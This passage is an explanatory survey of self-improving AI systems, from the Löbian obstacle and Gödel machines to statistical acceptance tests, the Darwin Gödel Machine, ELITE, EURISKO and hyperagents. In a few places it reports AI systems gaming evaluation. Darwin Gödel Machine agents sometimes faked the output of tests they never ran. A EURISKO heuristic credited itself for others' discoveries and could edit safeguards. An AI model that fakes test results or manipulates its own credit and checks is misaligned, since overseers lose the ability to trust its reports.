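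Axioms for a real environment are also hard to write. The coding agent from the first section improved after it gave itself a tool for viewing part of a file. Proving in advance that the tool would help would require axioms about the computer and the text of the tool, which are available. It would also require deriving how a foundation model with billions of weights will use the tool. A proof could in principle do this for any single job by following the model's whole calculation. But the proof would also need some knowledge of the jobs that users will bring next month, and nobody has a usable theory of those.

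### Trusting a successor's proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, identified a problem with proofs about a successor that also relies on proofs. Suppose that program A acts only when it can prove, in some formal logic L, that the action is good. A considers replacing itself with B, which works the same way but searches faster. A cannot check B's future actions one by one, because B is meant to find proofs that A has not found. So A needs a general argument: B will act only if L proves that the action is good, whatever L proves is true, and therefore B's actions will be good.

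The second step of that argument fails. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if L contains a proof of "if L proves φ, then φ", L already contains a proof of φ. With □φ for "L proves φ", the derivation goes as follows:

1. Self-reference makes it possible to write a sentence ψ that is equivalent, in L, to □ψ → φ ("if L proves ψ, then φ").
2. From a proof of ψ, L can get a proof of φ, since whenever L proves ψ it also proves □ψ. L can itself prove this fact, which is □ψ → □φ.
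3. Suppose L also proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2 this gives □ψ → φ, which is ψ.
4. L has now proved ψ, so it also proves □ψ, and φ follows from the two.

If L could prove its own trustworthiness for every sentence, it could do so for 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent logic rich enough for step 1 therefore cannot contain the general argument A needs. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

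The obstacle affects exactly the rewrites that set a Gödel machine apart from Hutter's algorithm. Schmidhuber suggests that the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may be easy to prove. But a faster searcher is valuable because it leads to earlier rewrites, and these are good only if what the searcher proves is true. The simple proof he has in mind seems to need the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that a straightforward logical model can prevent an agent from justifying "even obviously safe rewrites".

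Fallenstein and Soares also found that simply letting the agent trust its successors creates the opposite problem, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today's version leaves it to tomorrow's version, which will either press the button or make sure that a later version does. Every version can reason this way, so none of them ever presses the button.

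One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms, because a stronger logic can prove that a weaker one is sound. But the logic then gets weaker with each generation, which is a poor basis for a machine meant to keep improving. Fallenstein and Soares instead restricted the environment, and showed that certain agents can approve successors like themselves if the agents can prove some convenient facts about that environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gave one class of such environments. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the results up to then covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which aim for an outcome that is good enough.

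Others have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the conditions behind the derivation above. The usual logics in game theory and philosophy meet those conditions and become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. The essay *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* keeps the logic unchanged and gives the agent a belief, held outside L, that proofs in L are reliable. This lets A accept a proof in L from any source, but it is less clear whether A can trust a complete copy of itself, which would act on the outside belief as well as on proofs.

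Using probability may be a better approach. An agent that considers its own proofs very likely to be right has not asserted that they are always right, so the derivation cannot start. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not turn it into a positive result, and sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a weaker requirement, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. All of this work is about idealised agents and does not shorten the proofs for a real system.

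### Accepting strong evidence instead of proof

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine that found and made a useful rewrite. Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published a paper in 2012 on steps towards building one. More recently, Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, has argued that program verification software and large language models make it worth trying again to build systems that modify themselves using proofs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, she would require each modification to come with a proof that stated properties of the system still hold afterwards. It is much easier to prove, say, that a change keeps a program from crashing than to prove that the change is the best use of the machine's remaining lifetime.

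A different approach is to accept a small risk of error. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh examples, in a framework they call SGM. In one form of the test, *X* is +1 on an example that only the new version gets right, −1 on one that only the old version gets right, and 0 otherwise. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on the new version each time. After *n* examples, the stake is

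$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i).$$

The system accepts the change if the stake reaches 1/α. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches this level is at most α. With α = 0.025 the stake has to reach 40, which takes ten wins in a row if the gambler bets half the stake each time. The guarantee holds however often the system checks the result, whereas an ordinary test with a fixed sample size becomes unreliable if one keeps checking and stops when the result looks favourable.

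A self-programming system makes many such tests. If each has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, about one useless change in twenty will get through. SGM therefore sets a limit δ on the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement, and divides it among the attempts. One possible share for attempt *k* is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \alpha_k = \delta.$$

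With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. At the tenth attempt, the gambler's stake has to reach 2,200. Adding up the shares gives the overall limit, which holds even if each proposal depends on the results of earlier ones, as long as each test is valid for the candidate it examines.

SGM drops two parts of Schmidhuber's design. A Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher, but SGM cannot change the evaluator, the access to test data or the record of how much of δ it has used. SGM's test also compares the old and new versions on one fixed measure of performance, rather than comparing the futures that would follow from each, so the argument against local maxima no longer applies.

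Evidence can also be expensive. For a simple test with a fixed sample, Wu and colleagues show that

$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

examples are enough to detect a true gain μ, with a probability of at most β of missing it. For a gain of one percentage point, with α = 0.025 and β = 0.1, that is about 236,000 examples. For a gain of ten points it is about 2,400. Better tests may need fewer, but coding benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks.

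### What the statistical versions have achieved

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a small numerical problem in which they could calculate the true effect of every change. In each of 2,000 runs, the system had 40 rounds to adjust a method for estimating 36 integrals. When it accepted every change that looked good on eight comparisons, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that brought no improvement. With SGM, no run made this error, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but SGM needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the 5% level, with no overall limit, also produced no errors, used fewer comparisons than SGM and did very slightly better. Under a stricter standard of accuracy, even accepting changes on eight comparisons produced no errors.

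In simulations with noisier results, SGM accepted a useless change in at most 0.2% of runs, against 3.35–3.95% for separate tests at the 5% level. It also ended with lower performance and used more comparisons in all four settings. Nearly all the errors it avoided were accepting changes with no effect, which does little damage. By the tenth attempt, its test had become so strict that a real gain of 0.10 passed less than 5% of the time, compared with 29% at the 5% level.

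The only test on a real learning system had two rounds. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and let the system propose a lower learning rate, the number that sets how far the weights move at each update. On 25,000 random draws from a pool of test images, only the new version was right 3,941 times and only the old one 954 times, so the system accepted the change. The next proposal had scored 0.4 percentage points better in development, but on new draws only the proposed version was right 401 times and only the current one 405 times, so the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions give little evidence of how often it would go wrong over hundreds of decisions. In the September 2026 version, Wu and colleagues stopped counting their earlier learning runs as evidence for the method because the recorded bounds did not support all the acceptances.

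They also proved that the expected number of accepted changes is finite if the shares of δ add up to a finite total and the evidence from any one test has a fixed maximum strength. To keep improving indefinitely, the system would need stronger and stronger evidence.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, studied agents that learn from their failures, where a repair may spoil something that used to work. If the agent fails on a fraction *Z* of its tasks, and the change alters expected results on the others by no more than δ on average (δ here is a tolerance for change, not a probability of error), then

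$$\text{overall gain} \;\ge\; L - (1 - Z)\,\delta,$$

where *L* is what the tasks it used to fail contribute to the gain. An agent that fails 40% of its tasks and allows a change of five points on the rest could lose three points overall, so it has to gain more than 7.5 points on average on the failed tasks. The acceptance rule estimates these quantities from a sample and allows for error in the estimates.

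Because the rule counts the whole allowance as a possible loss, no change can pass it, however good, once the agent's score is high enough. If answers are either right or wrong, and both δ and the combined estimation error are five points, this happens when the agent solves about 90% of its tasks. Measuring each candidate's actual losses raises this ceiling, but the remaining gains get smaller and harder to confirm. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a real improvement leaves the agent unable to produce another acceptable change. A Gödel machine with adequate axioms would account for this, because its target theorem covers the whole future.

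Moser and colleagues describe the corresponding limit for tests in general. If every test has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, a system can try every candidate and reliably find one that improves the measured score. But they construct a chain of changes in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, put a gate based on SGM into a larger agent at the bank JPMorgan Chase. He notes that the statistical guarantees assume data and evaluators that the learner does not influence, and he leaves open whether the guarantees hold when the agent produces its own. On 52 software-repair tasks, his additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one foundation model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. Sengupta left the gate on changes to the agent's scaffold out of the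 live runs to save time, so these gains are not evidence for that gate.

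## Keeping a change because it scores better

Most working self-programming systems try a change, measure the result, and build on the versions that did well, without a proof or a statistical guarantee. The difficulty is telling which change produced a good result and how much of the result was luck.

### Trial and error before foundation models

Richard Friedberg's *A Learning Machine* (1958) describes an early program that wrote other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. The tasks were as small as copying a bit from one memory location to another. The learning program stored two candidate instructions for each of the 64 positions and used one of them at a time. When a trial succeeded, it credited every instruction in use. It switched from instructions with poor records to their alternatives, and from time to time it replaced an old instruction with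 a random new one.

The program learned to solve a few such tasks, but Marvin Minsky remarked in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Copying a bit requires only a few of the 64 instructions, so most of the credit went to instructions that had contributed nothing. The score was also little help in finding improvements, because a program with one wrong instruction usually failed as completely as one with sixty.

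The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber published with Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering in 1997, gives credit according to the reward that follows a change. They designed it for a system that learns throughout a single life and can't go back to try two versions under the same conditions. Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward up to step *t*, and let *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ be the times of the changes still in force, oldest first. At certain checkpoints, the algorithm requires that

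$$\frac{R(t)}{t} \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} \;<\; \dots \;<\; \frac{R(t)-R(v_k)}{t-v_k}.$$

The average reward per step must be higher since the first change than over the whole life, and higher since each later change than since the one before it. If it isn't, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and checks again.

Suppose a system makes change A at step 1,000, when its total reward is 100, and change B at step 3,000, when the total is 400. At step 4,000 the total is 500. The average reward per step is 0.125 over the whole run, 0.133 since A and 0.1 since B, so the algorithm undoes B and keeps A.

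The steps include the time the system spends on learning, so a change must also improve the score enough to make up for the time spent finding it. Every checkpoint tests the surviving changes again, so a bad change won't survive forever because of early luck. But the algorithm can't separate a change's effect on the score from other causes, so B will stay if the environment happens to become easier just after it.

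### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Benchmarks largely avoid this problem, because every version can attempt the same tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang et al., released in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) relies on this, testing its coding agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and the agent has to change the project's code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has 225 exercises in six programming languages.

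Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. If an agent has solved a fraction α of its tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours high scores. The second favours agents that the search has not yet built on much. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 while it has no children and 0.05 once it has nine. By then, a childless agent that solves only 20% is almost as likely a choice, with a weight of 0.047.

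The next step is to work out what to change. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this, although they describe the agent as analysing its own logs. They used o1 because they found that it reasoned better than the other models available. It received the agent's source code, the log of one failed attempt, the agent's answer, and the hidden tests with their results. From these it had to propose one improvement that would help with any project.

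With the hidden tests in view, the easiest way to raise the score would be to write the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and the changes and found no sign of this. But agents did sometimes fake the output of tests they had never run, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, where some of the researchers worked.

The parent agent then makes the change, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its foundation model, and the new version attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of all 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 and only about half of the new versions could still edit code. All 200 tasks come from just three projects, Django, Sphinx and Astropy.

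The archive stores every version that can still edit code, whatever its score, but versions with low scores are less likely to be chosen as parents. Zhang and colleagues took this approach from research on open-ended search. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, had scored lower than their own parents.

The agent could change only its own code, not the foundation model, the selection formula or the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at making the next change to itself, since changing its own code is a coding task too.

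### Results after 80 rounds

The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. OpenHands, then the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The score on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

A programmer might have made many of the changes. Besides the line viewer, the final SWE-bench agent has a way to replace a single passage of a file. If its answer is empty or alters only test files, it tries again, up to three times in all. It also produces several answers and has a model choose the best.

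Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. In the first, the starting agent made every change, so improvements to the agent could not improve later changes. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot subset. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. It reached 23.0% on SWE-bench and stayed at 14.0% on Polyglot, because one bad change spoiled everything after it.

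So an improver that was never itself improved could still achieve 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. The other 11 may be partly due to higher spending, since the full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while each ablation cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% on the subset with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

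The changes made on SWE-bench also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the final agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent from the Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for the exercises, had a much smaller lead over the starting agent when run with other models. It scored 33.3% against 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 36.8% against 35.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference of about three exercises out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but it is very weak.

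SWE-bench Verified has since proved flawed. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had checked that every task was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score of 50% is therefore a poor measure of how many real problems an agent could fix. Comparing two versions that use the same model is safer, because both face the same faulty tests, but one version can still score higher by happening to meet a requirement that appears only in a test.

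### How much of a high score is luck

Foundation models give different answers on different attempts, so even an unchanged agent will not always get the same score. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving any given task. On 60 tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical distance from 40%, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{60}} \approx 0.063,$$

or about 6 points.

Now suppose a system produces 80 versions and none of the changes makes any difference, so all of them have this same ability. The highest of 80 such scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring version will score about 55%, which is 15 points too high. A graph of the best score so far would look like steady progress, because the maximum can't fall as more versions are added.

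Luck also affects the search. If two equally able versions have the same number of children, but one scored 55% and the other 40%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives the first 2.3 times the weight of the second.

To correct the error, one can test the winner again on new tasks. On 140 of them, its expected score is 40%, with a standard error of about 4 points. But if the first 60 results are also counted, the expected score over all 200 tasks is about 44.6%, so almost a third of the excess remains. The last stage of the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests has this weakness, since its 200 tasks include the earlier 60.

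Rerunning the same 60 tasks removes the luck of the first attempts, but it does not reveal whether a version's changes help only on those tasks. Held-out tasks, which the system never encounters while it improves, reveal both problems, but only if nobody uses them to choose the winner. If five equally able finalists attempt the 140 held-out tasks and the builder reports the highest score, that score will again be nearly 5 points too high on average.

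The example somewhat exaggerates the effect of luck. On a real benchmark, some tasks are so easy or so hard that every version gets the same result, which leaves less room for luck. Also, only about half of the 80 versions in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run got past the first test. Even without these differences, luck couldn't explain a rise from 20% to 50%. If all 80 versions had a true ability of 20%, the best score would be about 12 or 13 points too high on 60 tasks, and less than that on 200.

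On Polyglot, part of the gain disappeared on tasks outside the search. The starting agent did equally well on the 50 tasks used in the search and on the full set, but the final agent scored 38.0% on the 50 and 30.7% on the full set. If it again solved 19 of the 50, it solved about 29% of the other 175, compared with about 14% for the starting agent, so roughly three-fifths of the gain remained on those tasks.

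Zhang and colleagues' best evidence for general improvement is a test across benchmarks. They ran the agent from the SWE-bench run on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection. It solved 28.9%, twice as much as the starting agent and nearly as much as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The gain was small when they tested the Polyglot agent on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

### Other kinds of evidence

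The simplest alternative is to build only on the best version so far. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, did this, and counted cost and speed as well as correct answers. Their formula is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \frac{c}{\$10}\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \frac{t}{300\ \text{s}}\right),$$

where *p* is the score, *c* the cost per task and *t* the time per task, with *c* capped at $10 and *t* at 300 seconds. An agent that runs out of time gets half the value. Ten percentage points of score thus count as much as a saving of one minute or two dollars per task. The version with the highest *U* looks through the results of all earlier versions, picks an improvement and makes it.

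After 14 rounds, the score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks had risen from 17% to 53%, and the whole run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000. The score did not rise steadily, going from 44% to 27% and then to 53% in rounds 12 to 14. With 50 tasks the standard error is about 7 points, so luck probably explains part of these swings but hardly all of them. After a bad change, the system goes back to the best-scoring earlier version, but this means it also keeps going back to a version that was merely lucky. When Zhang and colleagues tried a similar rule in their own system, it reached 39.7% on SWE-bench instead of 50.0%.

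In an archive with many branches, a useful tool may exist in one branch and never reach the others. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, therefore pool the evidence from two parents. They choose the parents with the highest values of

$$\text{score} \times \sqrt{\text{novelty}},$$

where novelty is the average difference between the set of tasks a version solves and the sets that its four nearest neighbours solve. Each parent then sees the other's code changes, along with the log and outcome of a task the other failed, and produces one child.

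This system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified. A reimplementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7% with the same number of new agents, at a similar cost of about $13,000. The system's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with nine for the reimplementation's best agent. This fits the idea that sharing helps, but changes in the code may not account for the whole rise from 20.0% to 71.0%, because Weng and colleagues switched both systems to a stronger foundation model for the last third of the run.

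*Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) uses comparisons to narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose an agent fails a task that requires it to find the right file, understand it, edit it and run the tests. Any of these four abilities may be at fault. If the agent also fails a task that requires only planning and editing, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in the editing. The system compares one agent's attempts at different tasks in this way. If an agent from another branch solves a task that the first agent failed, whatever both agents did in the same way is unlikely to be the cause.

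The system chooses which agent to change in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier design that rates a version by how well all its descendants do, not just by its own score. Both systems had 200 task attempts and 24 changes. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, both began at 68.3%. The system with comparisons reached 78.3% and the other 73.3%, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. On Polyglot, both began at 50.8%, and the system with comparisons reached 93.2% while the other reached 77.9%. Removing comparisons between tasks lowered the final Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing comparisons between agents lowered it to 74.6%. Both kinds therefore seem to help, but the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

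Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe a system, ELITE, that used no task scores in its improvement loop. In each round, ELITE reads its own source code and writes seven proposals for fixing weaknesses it finds. It carries out each proposal in a separate copy of itself. Fixed scripts then check that each copy compiles, loads its tools and has changed only permitted files. The foundation model compares the code of the copies that pass, decides which changes fit together, and writes one new version that contains them. This version replaces the current one if it passes further checks of basic operation.

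In one round, one copy of the agent reported when a command had failed, but it timed out if the command printed too much. Another copy returned all the output but didn't report failures. ELITE combined the two, and the new tool returned 100,000 lines of output with the correct failure code. This is good evidence that the code does what the proposal intended, but only indirect evidence that the agent will solve more tasks.

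Even so, ELITE did nearly as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks guided the Darwin Gödel Machine's search. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and started from the same agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 810 task attempts and took about 43 hours, while ELITE made none and took about five hours. Ren and colleagues then tested the final agents on two other benchmarks, which neither system had used during the search. They also tried a variant of ELITE that kept whichever of the seven copies scored highest on 30 of the Pro tasks, instead of combining changes.

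| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (average of three runs) | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| ELITE (average of three runs) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the highest scorer (one run) | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 points on the Pro tasks that had guided its search, and nothing on the other two benchmarks. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because ELITE also gained far more on Pro than elsewhere without attempting any Pro tasks during its search. Pro must have left more room for improvement. But unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, ELITE also improved on the other two benchmarks. The variant that chose by score fits the same pattern, with the best result on Pro and lower results than ordinary ELITE on the other two, though a single run is weak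 evidence.

This differs from the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose SWE-bench agent doubled the starting score on Polyglot. Their starting agent solved only 14.2% of Polyglot and could gain a lot from a better editing tool. With a newer model, the starting agent already solved 64%. It may have had fewer general faults to fix, so more of the changes that raised its score may have been specific to the tasks. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin Gödel Machine did gain 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, in a single run, but again gained nothing on Polyglot.

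ELITE still depends on its scripts. When Ren and colleagues removed them, the final agent scored 59.4% on Pro, slightly less than the agent it had started from. The scripts also let some harmful changes through. In one run that the researchers examined closely, ELITE accepted five new versions in ten rounds, two of which solved fewer tasks than the versions they replaced.

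## Letting the system rewrite its own improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its tools and workflow, but not the step that chose what to rewrite. In every round, that step gave a model one failed attempt and prompted it for one improvement. Some faults don't show up in a single failure. For example, if an agent accepts nearly every paper it reviews, one mistaken acceptance looks like an ordinary error of judgement, and only a count over many papers reveals the bias. An improver that never makes such a count is unlikely to find the bias, however many rounds it runs.

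A second program could improve the improver, perhaps by enabling it to count, but the second program's own method would be fixed, and so would the method of a third program above it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues call this an infinite regress and propose self-reference to avoid it. The improver becomes part of the code it can change, so it needs no program above it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has this property in theory.

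Letting the improver rewrite itself removes the fixed limit but doesn't guarantee progress. An improver that fails to detect a fault in the solver may also fail to detect the weakness in itself that caused the failure.

### EURISKO

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat made an early attempt. His program AM, the Automated Mathematician, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose and extend mathematical concepts. AM could invent concepts but not heuristics, and its original heuristics suited the later concepts less and less. Lenat designed EURISKO, which he described in 1983, to overcome this. Ren and colleagues explain that EURISKO stored its heuristics as objects in the programming language Lisp and could generate, modify and test them.

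Each object had labelled parts, including a condition, an action and a number rating its worth. Suppose one heuristic proposes a narrower version of any rule that works only occasionally. That heuristic can apply to a rule about numbers, to another heuristic, or to itself.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Lenat won the national tournament in 1981 with a fleet that he and EURISKO had designed, and won again in 1982 after the rules had changed. EURISKO ran simulated battles overnight, and Lenat went through the results and discarded the poor ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win, and thought that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

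Lenat also reported a heuristic that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, although he could not at first see what it did. Whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could edit the program's ordinary code, including any safeguard placed there, so Lenat finally put a small part of the program where they could not change it.

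The first well-known system with editable heuristics ended up with a fixed layer that protected how it assigned credit. Lenat supplied much of the remaining judgement.

### Improvers that call a foundation model

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Tauman Kalai published in 2023, applies an improver to its own source code. The improver *I* is a short program that takes a solution *s* and a scoring function *u*, asks a language model for better versions of *s*, and returns the best one. To make an improver into something that can itself be improved, one needs a score for improvers. The researchers used the average result on a set of tasks *D*:

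$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s)\big), \qquad I_{t} = I_{t-1}\big(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1}\big).$$

In the second equation, the improver takes its own text as the solution to improve and returns its successor. With GPT-4 as the language model, the first improver, which asked for several new versions and picked the best, developed into programs that used known search methods such as genetic algorithms. Later improvers also did better on average with GPT-4, but they got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

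The score $\hat{u}$ measures how well an improver improves solutions to ordinary tasks, not how well it improves improvers, which is its job in the next round. The method assumes that the two abilities go together, which may be true, since both involve rewriting code.

Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues published in 2024, removes the separation between the improver and the program it improves. The agent reads its own code from memory while running and can replace any function there, including the ones that make the changes. It keeps no archive of versions to branch from, so each change starts from the result of the last one. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained little without its archive, which suggests that working without one is risky.

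### Solver and improver in one program

Zhang and colleagues use "hyperagent" to mean a single editable program that contains both a solver and an improver. Jenny Zhang was also first author of the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine. That system relied on the overlap between the coding skills its benchmark tested and those it needed to change itself. But an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

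The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its solver makes one call to a foundation model and returns the answer. Its improver has tools for running commands and editing files, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The improver also gets the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left. It may change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of model calls, in the solver or in itself. Each new hyperagent goes into an archive, from which the system picks parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

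Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report the median. They used four kinds of task:

- In coding, the agents worked on the Polyglot exercises.
- In paper review, they read an AI research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it.
- In robot reward design, they wrote a formula that rewards a simulated four-legged robot while it learns to move. The search used the task of walking forward. The final test asked for a reward that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible.
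- In mathematics, they graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

On coding, 80 rounds raised the hyperagent's score from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 38.0% and 30.7%. Making the improver editable brought no advantage here, but the hyperagent did about as well without a procedure designed for coding.

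For paper review and robot rewards, each run covered both kinds of task and lasted 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues then ran the best agent from each run on test tasks not used in the search. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
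| Hyperagents, always using the first improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure rather than a lack of any ability to review. One later version accepted 99% of papers and was right about 49% of the time, so the papers must have been split about evenly between accepted and rejected. An agent that always gave the same answer in the right format would therefore score about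 0.5, and the gain over that baseline is about 21 points.

The format also makes the ablations harder to interpret. The system that always used the first improver had a median score of 0.0, probably because in most runs it never produced a working reviewer, so we can't tell much from the comparison about how much better the other system's reviews were. In the joint runs, an agent that failed an early check on one kind of task was not evaluated further on either. The robot results are more informative because the starting agent sometimes produced a usable reward. The first improver raised the robot score to 0.213, and the editable one raised it to 0.372. Replacing each agent with its successor, instead of keeping an archive, gave a score of 0.116.

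These ablations compare the editable improver with a fixed one whose whole instruction is one sentence. A fixed improver can be much better. When people customised the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for the new tasks, it reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the hyperagents' lead over this version was not statistically significant in either domain. The experiments support the claim that a system can work out for itself much of what a person would otherwise have to write, but they don't show that its improver is better than a carefully written fixed one.

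With only five runs, though, Zhang and colleagues could easily have missed a real difference. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the size and direction of the differences between paired results. If they paired the five runs of one method with the five of another, the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/2⁵, or about 0.031, and it requires all five differences to go the same way. If one goes the other way, the *p*-value is at least 0.0625, above the usual limit of 0.05. A two-sided test on five pairs can never get below that limit.

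The hyperagents' rewards nearly always taught the robot to jump, which lifts its body higher than standing does, while the customised system often produced rewards for standing tall.

### What the improver changed in itself

The first improver could look at earlier results but had no instruction to do so. Later improvers contained code that read the result files before making any change, calculated success rates and added a summary to their own instructions. Another addition counted how often the reviewer gave each answer and warned the improver when one answer dominated, a fault that a single failure doesn't reveal. After a warning that one version of the reviewer accepted 99% of papers, the improver corrected the balance and accuracy rose to 63%.

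Some improvers also wrote notes for later rounds. In one set of notes, the improver recorded that version 55 was right 63% of the time but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced at 61%, and that version 66 had become far too lenient and fallen to 52%. It proposed combining the strengths of the first two. At version 39 in the same run, the system had tried telling the reviewer to be rigorous and critical. By version 54, it had concluded that such instructions were unreliable and written down the rule "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". The reviewer then began listing weaknesses from a checklist before deciding.

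Another improver adjusted its plans to the number of rounds left. It considered changes to the basic design when more than five rounds remained, but only repairs and small adjustments when there were two or fewer. Zhang and colleagues had not asked for any of these features.

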